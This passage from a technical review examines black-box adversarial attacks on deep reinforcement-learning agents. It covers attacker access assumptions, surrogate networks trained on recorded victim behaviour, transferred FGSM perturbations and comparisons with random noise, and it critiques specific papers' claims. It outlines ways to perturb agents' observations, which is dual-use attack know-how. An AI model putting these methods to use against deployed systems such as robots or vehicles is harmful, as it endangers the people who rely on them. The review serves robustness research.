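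In Behzadan and Munir's threat model, the attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates its target network, the copy of the Q-network that DQN uses to compute training targets. The attacker does not know the exact architecture, but Behzadan and Munir suggest guessing it from the input type, since image inputs usually indicate a convolutional network. They also suggest that an attacker who did not know the reward function could infer it from the victim's behaviour.

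In a separate test of transfer, more than 70% of the perturbations computed on the victim's network also affected a second network. That network had a similar architecture and had trained on the victim's stored experience, which few outsiders could obtain. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well perturbations would transfer if the attacker's surrogate were built from poorer information.

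### Is Zhao and colleagues' assumption the strongest?

Zhao and colleagues call the earlier transfer attacks "grey-box" and claim that their own attack makes a stronger black-box assumption. Their table compares attacks by whether the attacker has access to the victim's weights, network structure, training algorithm and training environment, and only their own attacker has access to none of these.

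Their entries for the 2017 attacks by Huang and colleagues match that paper. But Xiao and colleagues list the architecture as unknown in the same kind of transfer attack, although the attacker in the original paper knows it.

Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about what Behzadan and Munir's attacker can access. They correctly list the attacker in their table as having no access to the victim's weights or network structure, but they say in their text that the attacker periodically samples both. Behzadan and Munir did sample the victim's networks at intervals, but only to test whether the networks were vulnerable. Their attack relies on a replica of the victim's network. Zhao and colleagues repeat both the statement and the table in a later, shorter version of their paper.

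They also write that all previous work approximated the victim by training another reinforcement-learning agent on the same task. This is only partly true of Behzadan and Munir's work, where the replica learns from the victim's experience instead of playing the game.

More importantly, the four columns leave out what the attacker reads and changes. Zhao and colleagues record 500 episodes of the victim's inputs and actions. If an episode has 1,000 decisions, that makes half a million examples, or about nine hours of play at 15 decisions a second. During the attack, their attacker must keep reading inputs and actions, and must change the current input before the victim acts on it. It also has to know the input format and the possible actions.

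Zhao and colleagues' attacker is not strictly weaker than the attacker in the 2017 paper who does not know the algorithm, because it needs recordings and the 2017 attacker does not. It can do without the environment, whereas the 2017 attacker needs the environment and the architecture but could attack a victim it has never seen play. Zhao and colleagues make the strictest assumption about the victim's training and internals, but not necessarily the strictest overall. Their attacker also has a restriction that their table omits, which is that it cannot change images the victim has already stored.

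### Watching the victim and querying it

Recordings show what the victim does in the situations it meets. A good Pong player rarely lets the ball get far from its paddle, so recordings contain few examples of how it responds when it is badly out of position. They also contain no perturbed images, unless someone has already attacked the victim. An attacker who can query the victim can test both cases.

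Estimating a gradient by querying the victim takes many queries, however. The finite-difference attack of Xiao and colleagues raises and lowers each input number in turn and measures how a loss computed from the victim's output changes. A stack of four Atari images contains 28,224 numbers, so a single perturbation takes 56,448 queries. If the victim makes 15 decisions a second, attacking every decision would require nearly 850,000 queries a second. Xiao and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time use and propose ways to sample fewer pixels.

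Zhao and colleagues do not let the attacker query the victim, and they call continuous querying infeasible in reinforcement learning. That is reasonable once the victim is in use, but an attacker may be able to query it beforehand. SEBA does all its querying before the attack. For Atari, it uses 80,000 steps in the real environment and 400,000 victim queries. There are more queries than steps because SEBA also trains on images generated by a learned simulator, and the victim has to respond to those too. An attacker who could only watch the victim play could not get its responses to these images.

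Attacks also differ in which of the victim's outputs they need. The imitation attack of Xiao and colleagues collects the victim's Q-values, which show how close each rejected action came to being chosen. SEBA needs only the victim's actions and the rewards from the environment. A deployed agent is much more likely to reveal its actions than its Q-values.

### Where this access is realistic

He et al. write that attackers can typically read an agent's states, actions and rewards, and that this condition is easily met in the real world. They cite two earlier attack papers as support, but no deployed system. How easily an attacker can read this data depends on the attacker's position relative to the system.

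In a video game, an opponent may see the same screen as the agent and can watch its moves. Outside games, it is usually easier to watch an agent act than to see what it observes. Zhao and colleagues motivate their attack with air combat, in which a pilot studies how enemy aircraft manoeuvre and looks for tactics to break their lock. The pilot can record the manoeuvres but not the enemy's sensor readings, which are half of the data in the experiments. The pilot also can't add a chosen number to each reading. Flying differently changes the readings, but it also changes the true state of the fight.

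Software offers more precise control. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could install a virus in the program that processes camera images, or alter images as they travel wirelessly between a robot and a computer. An attacker who can install a virus may also be able to copy the network's parameters, which would make the attack white-box, or change the actions directly. The wireless link fits the black-box setting better. If the policy runs on a remote computer, an attacker on the link could read the images going out and the commands coming back, and alter the images, without access to the neural network. Encryption and authentication would block this route, however good the surrogate. An attacker who can also rewrite the commands does not need adversarial images, unless forged commands are easier to notice.

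An attacker can change the victim's physical surroundings without breaking into any system. Behzadan and Munir mention rearranged objects and laser pointers, and Huang and colleagues mention paint on a road. The victim sees these changes through its own camera, so the attacker cannot set each pixel separately, and the effect varies with distance, angle and light. In their own comparison, Xiao and colleagues mark every observation attack as not physically feasible. The only attack they mark as physical changes the environment's dynamics, such as the surface of a road.

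Timing also constrains attacks that respond to the current input. According to Behzadan and Munir, an attacker can alter a state before the victim observes it by predicting the state, acting faster than the victim samples its surroundings, or delaying the observation. Their Pong agent samples the screen eight times a second, which leaves the attacker 125 milliseconds between samples. Computing a perturbation fits easily into that time. On powerful graphics processors, He et al. measured 5.3 milliseconds for FGSM on Pong and 1.56 for AAT. Intercepting the image and delivering the altered version in time is probably harder.

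Extensive querying is most plausible for someone who owns a copy of the victim. A buyer of a mass-produced robot could run it for days, feed it chosen images and then attack others that run the same version of the policy. This scenario assumes that the robot accepts images from the buyer and that its parameters are hidden. An independent tester working with the manufacturer could have the same access. But neither the buyer nor the tester could thereby alter what somebody else's robot sees, which every attack in the table requires.

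## Predicting an agent's actions from recorded behaviour

An attacker who can watch the victim but not query it has to learn its policy from examples. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce a demonstrator's choices. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a classifier with observations as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. Imitation learning usually aims to produce a model that can perform the demonstrator's task, whereas an attacker needs a model whose gradient resembles the victim's and, for some attacks, a forecast of the victim's next few actions.

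### The sequence-to-sequence surrogate

Zhao and colleagues take the design of their surrogate from machine translation. There, a sequence-to-sequence model turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Theirs turns a record of the victim's recent past into a forecast of its next actions:

$$(\hat a_t,\dots,\hat a_{t+m-1}) = f(A_{t-1},\, S_{t-1},\, o_t).$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ holds the last $n$ observations, $A_{t-1}$ holds the last $n$ actions, $o_t$ is the current observation, and hats mark predictions. One version of the model predicts only the next action ($m=1$) and another predicts the next ten ($m=10$). The phrase "approximated temporal information" in the paper's title refers to these predicted actions. It does not include estimates of reward or of which step is worth attacking.

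The network has three input branches, or heads.

- The observation head processes the past observations. For the Atari games it has six convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, three LSTM layers and two dense layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer is a recurrent layer that learns what to keep and what to discard from one step to the next. In a dense layer, every output depends on every input.
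- The action head processes the past actions with two LSTM layers and one dense layer.
- The current-observation head processes $o_t$ with five convolutional layers and two dense layers. It has no recurrent layer, since there is only one observation to read.

Cartpole has no images, so its heads have no convolutional layers and are smaller overall.

Each head condenses its input into a list of numbers. The network makes $m$ copies of each list, one for every step it predicts, adds the three lists together for each step, and turns the sums into actions with a final dense layer. The $m$ copies are identical, so this layer presumably has separate weights for each step, since otherwise it would predict the same action every time. To compute a perturbation, the attacker takes the gradient with respect to $o_t$ and leaves the recorded past unchanged.

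The training data come from the 500 recorded episodes. Zhao and colleagues shuffle the data and keep 10% for evaluation. Shuffling short extracts instead of whole episodes would inflate the test results, because neighbouring extracts from one game are almost the same, and the network would be tested on some after training on others. They describe the data set as a collection of episodes, which suggests that they kept the episodes whole.

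### The search for the input length

Zhao and colleagues have no formula for the best number of past steps $n$, so they search for it. For every length from 0 to 50, they train a surrogate for five epochs (passes through the training data) and measure its accuracy on the evaluation data. They then train a surrogate with the best length for the full 500 epochs. These are the lengths they chose and the accuracies they reached:

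| Game | Actions predicted | Past steps used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 50 | 93% |
| Cartpole | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 10 | 86% |
| Space Invaders | 10 | 5 | 82% |
| Pong | 1 | 2 | 97% |
| Pong | 10 | 10 | 97% |

The average accuracy is 90%. Zhao and colleagues claim accuracies above 80% for three training algorithms, but their table covers only victim agents trained with DQN. They also appear to have used the same evaluation data to choose the length and to report the accuracy, which would slightly inflate the figures.

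The researchers infer from the short input length for Pong that the Pong agent needs only short-term observations. The other lengths make this interpretation doubtful. The Space Invaders surrogate uses ten past steps to predict one action but only five to predict ten actions. Cartpole's length of 50 is the largest the search allowed, so a longer one might have scored better. Yet history should matter least in Cartpole, because its four input numbers already include the velocities of the cart and the pole. A victim agent that receives only those numbers chooses its action without any history.

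The search may have picked the history lengths at which the network learned fastest in five epochs. It also tried a length of zero, which would show how much the history adds, but Zhao and colleagues do not report the accuracy for that or any other rejected length. The table therefore shows that the surrogate predicts well with history, but does not show whether it would predict worse without it.

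A long input also delays the attack. The attacker has to record $n$ steps before the surrogate can make its first prediction, so it can't attack during the first 50 steps of each Cartpole episode. After that, the attacker can attack at every step.

### From single actions to whole sequences

Zhao and colleagues do not define accuracy for a sequence of ten actions. The natural reading is the share of individual actions that the surrogate predicts correctly. If errors were independent of one another, the chance of getting all ten right would be

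$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74 \quad\text{for Pong}, \qquad 0.82^{10} \approx 0.14 \quad\text{for Space Invaders}.$$

If errors were independent, 16% of the Cartpole sequences would be entirely correct. Real errors probably cluster around difficult moments, which leaves more sequences free of errors. Pong averages 0.3 errors per sequence, so without assuming independence, the share of entirely correct sequences could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Space Invaders averages 1.8 errors per sequence, so its share could be anywhere from 0 to 82%.

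An average over ten steps also doesn't show how accuracy changes as predictions reach further ahead. An average of 82% could mean 82% at every step, or a steady decline from 90% for the next action to 74% for the tenth. An attacker who wants to affect an action several steps ahead needs to know the accuracy at that step.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a stricter measure that counts a prediction as correct only if all of the next five actions are right. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them. One agent was MuZero, which searches possible continuations in a learned model of the game before each move. A predictor trained on 50,000 recorded steps and given only the current state and action got 40% of the five-action sequences right. If errors were independent,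 that would correspond to about 83% accuracy per action, close to that of the ten-action surrogates for Cartpole and Space Invaders.

The success rate rose to 87% when the predictor also received MuZero's plan, the continuation that its search had visited most. A black-box attacker cannot read this plan. For two agents without explicit plans, Chung and colleagues instead ran each agent's policy forward in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predictor. These predictors did even better than those given a planning agent's plans. An attacker with query access could do something similar, since running a policy forward requires only its outputs. But when the learned model was poor, this method's action predictions generally lost more accuracy than those of the plan-based method.

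### Copying the previous action

The accuracies in the table would be easier to interpret next to a simple baseline, such as predicting that the victim will repeat its last action. Games move slowly compared with an agent that makes 15 decisions a second, so the agent can often repeat actions. If the victim repeats its action on 90% of steps, a surrogate that only copies the last action will predict the next one with 90% accuracy.

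Copying the victim's last action works less well over longer stretches. If the victim switches with probability 0.1 at each step and doesn't go back to its earlier action, copying gets the $k$-th future action right with probability $0.9^k$, which averages 59% over ten steps. For copying to average 97%, the victim would have to repeat its action about 99.5% of the time. Copying alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ten-action result in Pong. It could explain much more of the one-action results, depending on the game. Copying would work poorly, for example, on an agent that balances a pole by alternating between left and right.

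Models trained by imitation learning commonly fail by copying the previous action. When a demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time, a model can come very close to the best possible training score by learning to recover the previous action, according to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Zhao and colleagues make this shortcut especially easy by giving the surrogate the past actions as a separate input. Removing that input might not prevent copying, because earlier evidence cited in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that imitators commonly work out the past actions from a history of observations.

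Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes cloned agents that have low error on both training and validation data but perform poorly once they control the task. In its example, a demonstrator brakes for a pedestrian, but the clone repeats its previous action and drives on. Few steps in a recording contain such a change, so getting them wrong barely affects the average error. Similarly, if a Pong victim changes its action on 10% of steps, a surrogate with 97% accuracy could be wrong on up to 30% of those changes.

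Additional information can make an imitator worse, because the imitator may rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's decision without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this effect in several control tasks and in realistic driving settings. In an experiment on 20 games in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), superimposing labels for past actions on the images reduced the performance of ordinary cloned agents by an average of 47.8%. The problem also occurs in tasks without images, since Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use Cartpole as one of their two test cases.

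These studies judge an imitator by how well it plays, which does not matter to an attacker. But copying past actions could also make the surrogate's gradient unreliable. A surrogate that relies mostly on past actions hardly uses the current observation, which is the only input the attacker can change. The training data then do little to determine how the surrogate responds to that observation. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so it would still use the full perturbation budget, but in a partly arbitrary direction. Zhao and colleagues do not report two tests that would show whether this happened to their surrogate: its accuracy on the steps where the victim changes action, and the flip rate with the action head removed.

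### When the attack leaves the recorded situations

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. An imitator that takes control breaks this assumption because its actions affect the inputs it receives next. This mismatch is called distribution shift. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that it leads to a bound on how much worse the imitator can perform than the expert, and that this bound grows with the square of the task's length.

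The bound applies to a task of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and to a demonstrator that always chooses the same action in the same situation. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action at step $t$ in the situations the demonstrator meets, and let $e$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the imitator follows the demonstrator exactly. The mistake may take it somewhere the training data do not cover, and in the worst case it then pays the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore adds at most $T$ to the total cost, and its probability is at most $e_t$. Summing over all steps gives

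$$J_{\text{imitator}} \;\le\; J_{\text{demonstrator}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,T \;=\; J_{\text{demonstrator}} + T^2 e,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With an error rate of 3% and ten steps, the imitator's extra cost is at most 3. If a mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later steps, it would be 0.3. For a thousand steps, the bound is 30,000, although the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. It is informative only if the error rate is below $1/T$, or 0.1% in this case. As a worst case, it also ignores any ability to recover.

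Zhao and colleagues' surrogate never plays the game, so the bound does not apply to it directly. While the victim plays undisturbed, the surrogate's errors do not affect its later inputs, so their expected number grows only in proportion to the number of steps. During an attack, however, each successful flip can move the victim into a situation that is rare or absent in the recordings, where the surrogate's accuracy on normal play is a poor guide to its accuracy. The more effective the attack is, the sooner this happens. Even in a familiar situation, the victim's stack now contains perturbed images, which the recordings lack.

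Zhao and colleagues observe that attacks weaken as they proceed, which fits this account. They compare the weakening to cascading errors in imitation learning, and suggest that the attacker is limited by how well it knows the victim's policy for recovering from mistakes. They also expect this limit to hinder attackers who want to cause a specific wrong action. An attacker who has never seen the victim take an action is unlikely to know whether it would do the most harm. However, they do not report the surrogate's accuracy during an attack, which would test the explanation directly.

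An attacker could try to fix this problem by collecting better data. Ross and Bagnell propose training an imitator over several episodes, gradually passing control to it from the demonstrator, so that it learns from the situations its own behaviour creates. An attacker could similarly attack, record how the victim responds, retrain the surrogate on these recordings and attack again. This needs no new kind of access, since Zhao and colleagues' attacker already reads the victim's inputs and actions during the attack. But the first attacks would have to rely on a surrogate that does not yet predict the victim's actions well.

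### Learning from action values

Xiao and colleagues train their surrogate on the victim's Q-values by policy distillation, a technique for transferring a policy from one network to another. Their data set pairs short observation sequences with the victim's Q-values for every action. For each example $i$, they convert the Q-values $q_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q_i/\tau)$, and train the surrogate's own probabilities $\hat p_i$ to match by minimising

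$$L = \sum_i \sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\hat p_i(a)}.$$

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between Q-values affect the probabilities. Suppose the victim's Q-values for three actions are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and almost exactly 0. A recording would contain only the first action, but the Q-values also show that the second was nearly as good, so a small perturbation might cause it. The third would be much harder to cause.

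Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a DQN agent in TORCS, a driving simulator, with L-infinity budgets of 0.05 and 0.1. FGSM perturbations computed on the distilled surrogate did more damage than perturbations transferred from separately trained agents, whether or not the surrogate had the victim's architecture. This suggests that imitating the particular victim works better than training another agent for the same task. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the Q-values, because it didn't include a surrogate trained on actions alone for comparison.

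### Learning from some of the signals

Some attackers may not even be able to read the victim's actions. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers a vehicle that sends camera images to a server over a wireless network and receives commands through a separate channel, which may be encrypted. The attacker can always read and alter the observations but can never run the environment. Whether it can also read the actions and rewards varies. The paper calls the attacker's models proxies because some perform a different task from the victim.

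- With observations alone, the attacker trains a "psychic", which predicts the next image from the current input. The movement of a paddle between images shows which action the victim took, so a network that predicts the paddle's next position has to learn something about the policy.
- With observations and rewards, it trains an "assessor", which estimates the discounted return that the victim will collect from the current state. The attacker calculates the correct values from the recorded rewards after each episode has ended.
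- With observations and actions, it trains an "imitator", which is an ordinary classifier that predicts the victim's action.

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a perturbation can transfer between networks with very different outputs if their tasks are related. A network that predicts the next image of Breakout and a network that plays Breakout must both respond to the ball and the paddle. Their gradients with respect to the image may therefore have a similar pattern, and FGSM relies almost entirely on this gradient to compute a perturbation.

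The researchers tested the snooping attacks on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They first trained the victims with random noise in their inputs, because even small random noise harmed agents trained without it. Losses under attack were then more likely to come from the direction of the perturbation than from the mere presence of noise. The attack perturbed the whole stack of four images at every step. For comparison, the researchers also trained a surrogate identical to the victim in the victim's own environment, which none of the snooping attackers could do.

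| Proxy | Signals besides observations | Effect compared with the environment-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Actions | Comparable in all four games |
| Assessor | Rewards | Generally needed a larger perturbation for the same damage |
| Psychic | None | Weaker in general, roughly equal in Breakout |

Inkawhich and colleagues think the psychic succeeds in Breakout because the game is predictable. In Pong and Seaquest, opponents and fish also move, so much of what the psychic learns is unrelated to the victim's choices. They attribute the assessor's weak results to rewards that are too rare and variable to estimate precisely. The paper plots these comparisons as curves without giving exact figures. An iterative attack with momentum did no better than the one-step version, possibly because repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy.

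The imitator proxy receives the same four images as the victim and predicts a single action, with no recurrent layers and no record of past actions. It still matched a surrogate trained in the victim's environment, so transfer in these four games did not require a longer history. A longer history might still help an attacker with less data. The snooping proxies trained for 2.5 million iterations, and if each iteration is one batch of 64 examples, they used about 5.3 million observations. This is about ten times as many as 500 episodes of 1,000 decisions would provide. Neither paper compares a one-step imitator with a sequence model on the same victim.

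Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as, to their knowledge, the first fully black-box attack on reinforcement-learning agents. The snooping paper appeared earlier, in May 2019, and their November 2019 preprint does not cite it. Its attacker with an imitator also works without access to the victim's parameters, architecture, training algorithm or environment. Zhao and colleagues add the forecast of several actions and the restriction to the newest image.

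An attacker who can read all the signals can also use its proxies to decide when to attack. For each possible action, a version of the psychic that also takes the action as input predicts the next image, and the assessor estimates that image's value. The attacker perturbs the observation only if these values differ enough. With perturbations computed on the imitator, this did markedly more damage than attacking at random steps, but less than an attack that used an environment-trained surrogate for both the timing and the perturbations. Inkawhich and colleagues think the assessor's unreliable estimates are the main limitation. The assessor learned only from situations produced by the victim's own play, so its estimates are likely to be worst for the actions that a good player avoids, which are the ones the attacker wants to cause.

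## Whether transferred perturbations beat random noise

An attacker can add random noise to the victim's observations without recordings, a surrogate or a gradient, so a transferred perturbation is worth using only if it does more damage than noise of the same size. Zhao and colleagues found that their perturbations changed more actions than such noise did, but hardly lowered the return any further. They concluded that earlier research on attacking agents had lacked a proper baseline.

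### The reward experiments

The experiments cover Cartpole, Space Invaders and Pong. The three Cartpole victims were trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow. The plotted results for the two Atari games are for DQN victims only, although the preprint introduces them as results for all three algorithms.

The attacker first records enough steps to fill the surrogate's input, then perturbs the observations using FGSM or PGD. In the action prediction version, it tries to change the victim's next action. In the action sequence version, which the team ran on the Atari games, it tries to change one of the ten predicted actions, chosen at random. Neither version targets a specific new action. The baseline is Gaussian noise, which changes each input number by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. The plots show mean return over 20 runs against the L2 norm of the perturbation, with error bars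 of one standard deviation.

Because the attack starts late, the victim keeps the reward it collected before then. Standard Cartpole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, so after 50 steps of recording the victim will score at least 50 points whatever the attack does.

The victim agents differed greatly in how large a perturbation they could withstand. An L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but it took at least 4.0 to affect the Space Invaders agent. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 image, these are changes of about 0.0095 and 0.048 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each game, FGSM, PGD and noise performed similarly.

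Returns also varied widely between runs of the same attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the starting state, since an agent that is far from danger when the attack begins is harder to make fail. This variation makes differences between attacks hard to detect with 20 runs each. At that sample size, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the two averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so a smaller advantage for the crafted perturbations could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues write that nothing "significantly outperforms random jamming", but they report no significance test.

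### More flips but similar returns

On Cartpole, FGSM and PGD changed a larger share of the victim's actions than random noise of the same L2 norm, regardless of which algorithm had trained the victim. The return did not fall correspondingly, which could have several explanations.

Many of the flips may have been harmless, because a perturbation most easily flips the victim's decision when its value estimates for the two actions are almost equal. By those estimates, switching actions reduces the expected return very little.

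The victim can also recover. Suppose each correct push of the cart undoes one wrong push. An attack that flips 40% of the pushes causes twice as many errors as one that flips 20%, but in both cases the correct pushes outnumber the wrong ones, so the pole usually stays up and the return is almost the same.

Finally, the surrogate's perturbations may be no better than noise when the pole leans dangerously, which is when flips start to matter. The surrogate learns from recordings of a good Cartpole agent, and these rarely show the pole in that position. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the flip rate changed during an attack or which flips came before a fall.

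### How far ahead of noise a perturbation should be

A linear model gives an idea of the advantage to expect. Suppose the victim's preference for its current action is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weight vector $w$. A perturbation of L2 length $r$ that points directly against $w$ lowers the score by $r\|w\|_2$. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by only

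$$\frac{r\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and half the time it raises the score. The best perturbation is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as strong as typical noise. For the four inputs of Cartpole this is a factor of 2, and for the 7,056 pixels of an Atari image it is a factor of 84.

A black-box attacker has to use the surrogate's gradient instead. If this gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the victim's, a perturbation along it changes the score by $r\|w\|_2\cos\theta$. This change exceeds the typical effect of noise only if $\cos\theta > 1/\sqrt{n}$, which requires an angle below 60 degrees on Cartpole but only below about 89.3 degrees on an Atari image.

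Even a perfect surrogate would therefore have little advantage over noise on Cartpole. The Atari results are more surprising. If the linear approximation holds, a surrogate that has learned anything useful about how the victim responds to the current image should beat noise easily, but it did not. This suggests that the surrogate's gradient was close to arbitrary, as it would be if the surrogate mostly copied past actions. Alternatively, the perturbations may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

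### Why the choice of norm matters

Zhao and colleagues compare attacks by L2 norm. Perturbations with the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms, and vice versa. The table shows this for an 84 × 84 image, ignoring the clipping of pixels to the valid range.

| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| +0.01 or −0.01 at random for each pixel | 0.01 | 0.84 |
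| Uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian noise scaled to the L2 norm of FGSM | about 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian noise scaled to the largest change of FGSM | 0.01 | about 0.21 |

Gaussian noise matched to FGSM by L2 norm changes some pixels about four times as much as FGSM does. If the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, this noise exceeds it. Matching by L-infinity norm instead cuts the noise to about a quarter of that strength, which makes crafted perturbations look better by comparison.

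Zhao and colleagues' sample Pong perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.62 and a largest pixel change of 0.01. Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm would typically have a largest pixel change of about 0.03. Scaling the noise down to match the perturbation's largest pixel change would reduce its L2 norm to about 0.21.

Comparing attacks at equal L2 norm puts FGSM at a further disadvantage, because FGSM is designed for an L-infinity budget. It changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones, which doesn't matter under an L-infinity limit but uses up much of an L2 budget. If a linear victim responds equally to 1% of the pixels and ignores the rest, FGSM is about 8 times as strong as typical noise of the same L2 norm, while a perturbation along the gradient would be 84 times as strong as that noise.

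### Earlier comparisons with noise

Zhao and colleagues claim in their preprint that previous researchers' results also beat Gaussian noise only marginally, and call the missing baseline "a serious methodological deficiency". But at least one earlier paper, Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), had compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent playing Pong on images of 42 × 42 pixels, adding either FGSM perturbations or random noise to every frame. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. The L2 norms below follow from the image size.

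| Perturbation | Largest change | L2 norm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.042 | Successful attack |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.21 | Successful attack |
| Noise, β = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | Little effect |
| Noise, β = 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.21 | Severe loss of performance |

The weaker noise (β = 0.02) did little harm, even though its largest pixel change was 20 times that of the weaker FGSM perturbation and its L2 norm was more than 11 times as large. FGSM therefore does more harm for its size, whether size is measured by the largest change or the L2 norm. Unusually, the noise never darkens a pixel, so it brightens the image by β/2 on average. This brightening accounts for three quarters of the squared L2 norm. Without it, the weaker noise would still have an L2 norm of 0.24, nearly six times that of the weaker FGSM perturbation.

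Kos and Song used the victim's own gradients, so their experiment did not test transfer. It does contradict the claim that earlier attacks in general barely beat noise. Zhao and colleagues do not cite it, and they did not compare noise with perturbations computed on the victim's own network. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that perturbations from their particular surrogate did not clearly beat noise.

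The later version of Zhao and colleagues' paper moves partway towards this position. It limits the finding to "a fully Black-box setup" and drops the criticism of earlier work from the abstract, but the criticism still appears in the conclusion.

### Noise and transfer in a driving simulator

Xiao and colleagues also tested random noise in their 2019 experiments in the driving simulator TORCS. They added one pattern of uniform noise to every frame after the first $k$. They compared this with a single crafted pattern, computed from the average gradient over the first $k$ frames and added to the same later frames. In their 2022 version, the total reward over the first 500 frames was 571.4 without an attack.

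| Perturbation | L-infinity budget 0.05 | L-infinity budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random pattern, $k$ = 10 | 581.7 | 583.6 |
| Fixed random pattern, $k$ = 60 | 604.2 | 603.4 |
| Fixed pattern from the victim's gradients, $k$ = 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Fixed pattern from the victim's gradients, $k$ = 60 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Fixed pattern from gradients estimated by queries, $k$ = 10 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Fixed pattern from gradients estimated by queries, $k$ = 60 | 27.4 | 24.6 |
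| FGSM transferred from a surrogate, new for each frame | 45.2 | 18.6 |

Noise did no damage, while the transferred perturbations removed 92% of the reward at the smaller budget and 97% at the larger one.

The noise and FGSM perturbations were matched by L-infinity norm, which favours FGSM, but this cannot explain the result. If the noise was uniform between −ε and ε, its L2 norm was about 58% of FGSM's at the same budget. Noise at the 0.1 budget then had an L2 norm about 15% larger than FGSM's at the 0.05 budget, but the agent scored around 584 to 603 under that noise and only 45.2 under the transferred perturbation at 0.05.

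The experiment has other limits. The table does not report the spread between runs, and the surrogate was trained in the environment, which is not available to Zhao and colleagues' attacker. A fixed random pattern may be easier for a network to tolerate than noise that changes with every frame.

For Pong, Xiao and colleagues report results for transferred FGSM but not for random noise. At an L-infinity budget of 0.005, transferred FGSM cut the reward over the first 500 frames from 6 to −14, the same as FGSM using the victim's gradients. Kos and Song found that noise four times as large had little effect on their Pong agent. The agents and image sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that transfer can work well in Pong when the surrogate is good.

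An attacker does not necessarily need access to the environment to build a good surrogate, since the imitator used by Inkawhich and colleagues worked about as well as a surrogate trained in the environment. Their victims had trained with random noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the damage. The weak result of Zhao and colleagues is therefore probably due more to their surrogate, or to victims that were unusually sensitive to noise, than to black-box attacks in general.

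Random noise can still do almost as much damage as a crafted attack in some tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments, it nearly matched the maximal action difference attack on Walker2d but did far less damage on Ant. The noise baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

### Noise baselines since then

Some later work deliberately leaves out random noise. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) excludes it as a trivial attack that is easy to detect. The paper's own perturbations can destroy an Atari agent's performance within an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Noise within that budget is no larger by the same measure, so an experiment is needed to show whether it is easier to detect. Even if it is, a comparison with noise would still help measure how much of the damage comes from the perturbation's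 direction.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, defines a direction as highly sensitive if a small perturbation along it greatly reduces the expected return, while a random Gaussian perturbation of the same L2 length leaves the return roughly unchanged. Korkmaz prefers this to a definition based on changed actions, because a changed action may be harmless. The experiments use a perturbation size at which random directions have no significant effect on the return, so any large loss must come from the direction. With access to the victim's gradients, Korkmaz found that sensitive directions were strongly correlated across states of the same game, and in several cases across games.

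Two papers from 2026 test noise on teams of agents. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses uniform noise between −ε and ε as a baseline for a white-box attack on some members of a team. The attack aims to cause safety violations while leaving the team's reward largely intact, so a comparison with noise must cover safety cost as well as reward. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the observation of one randomly chosen agent at each step. It uses this noise, alongside FGSM and a learned attacker, mainly to train and compare robust teams. Noise is thus a recognised baseline, but these comparisons do not show whether a surrogate built from recordings can beat it.

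### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

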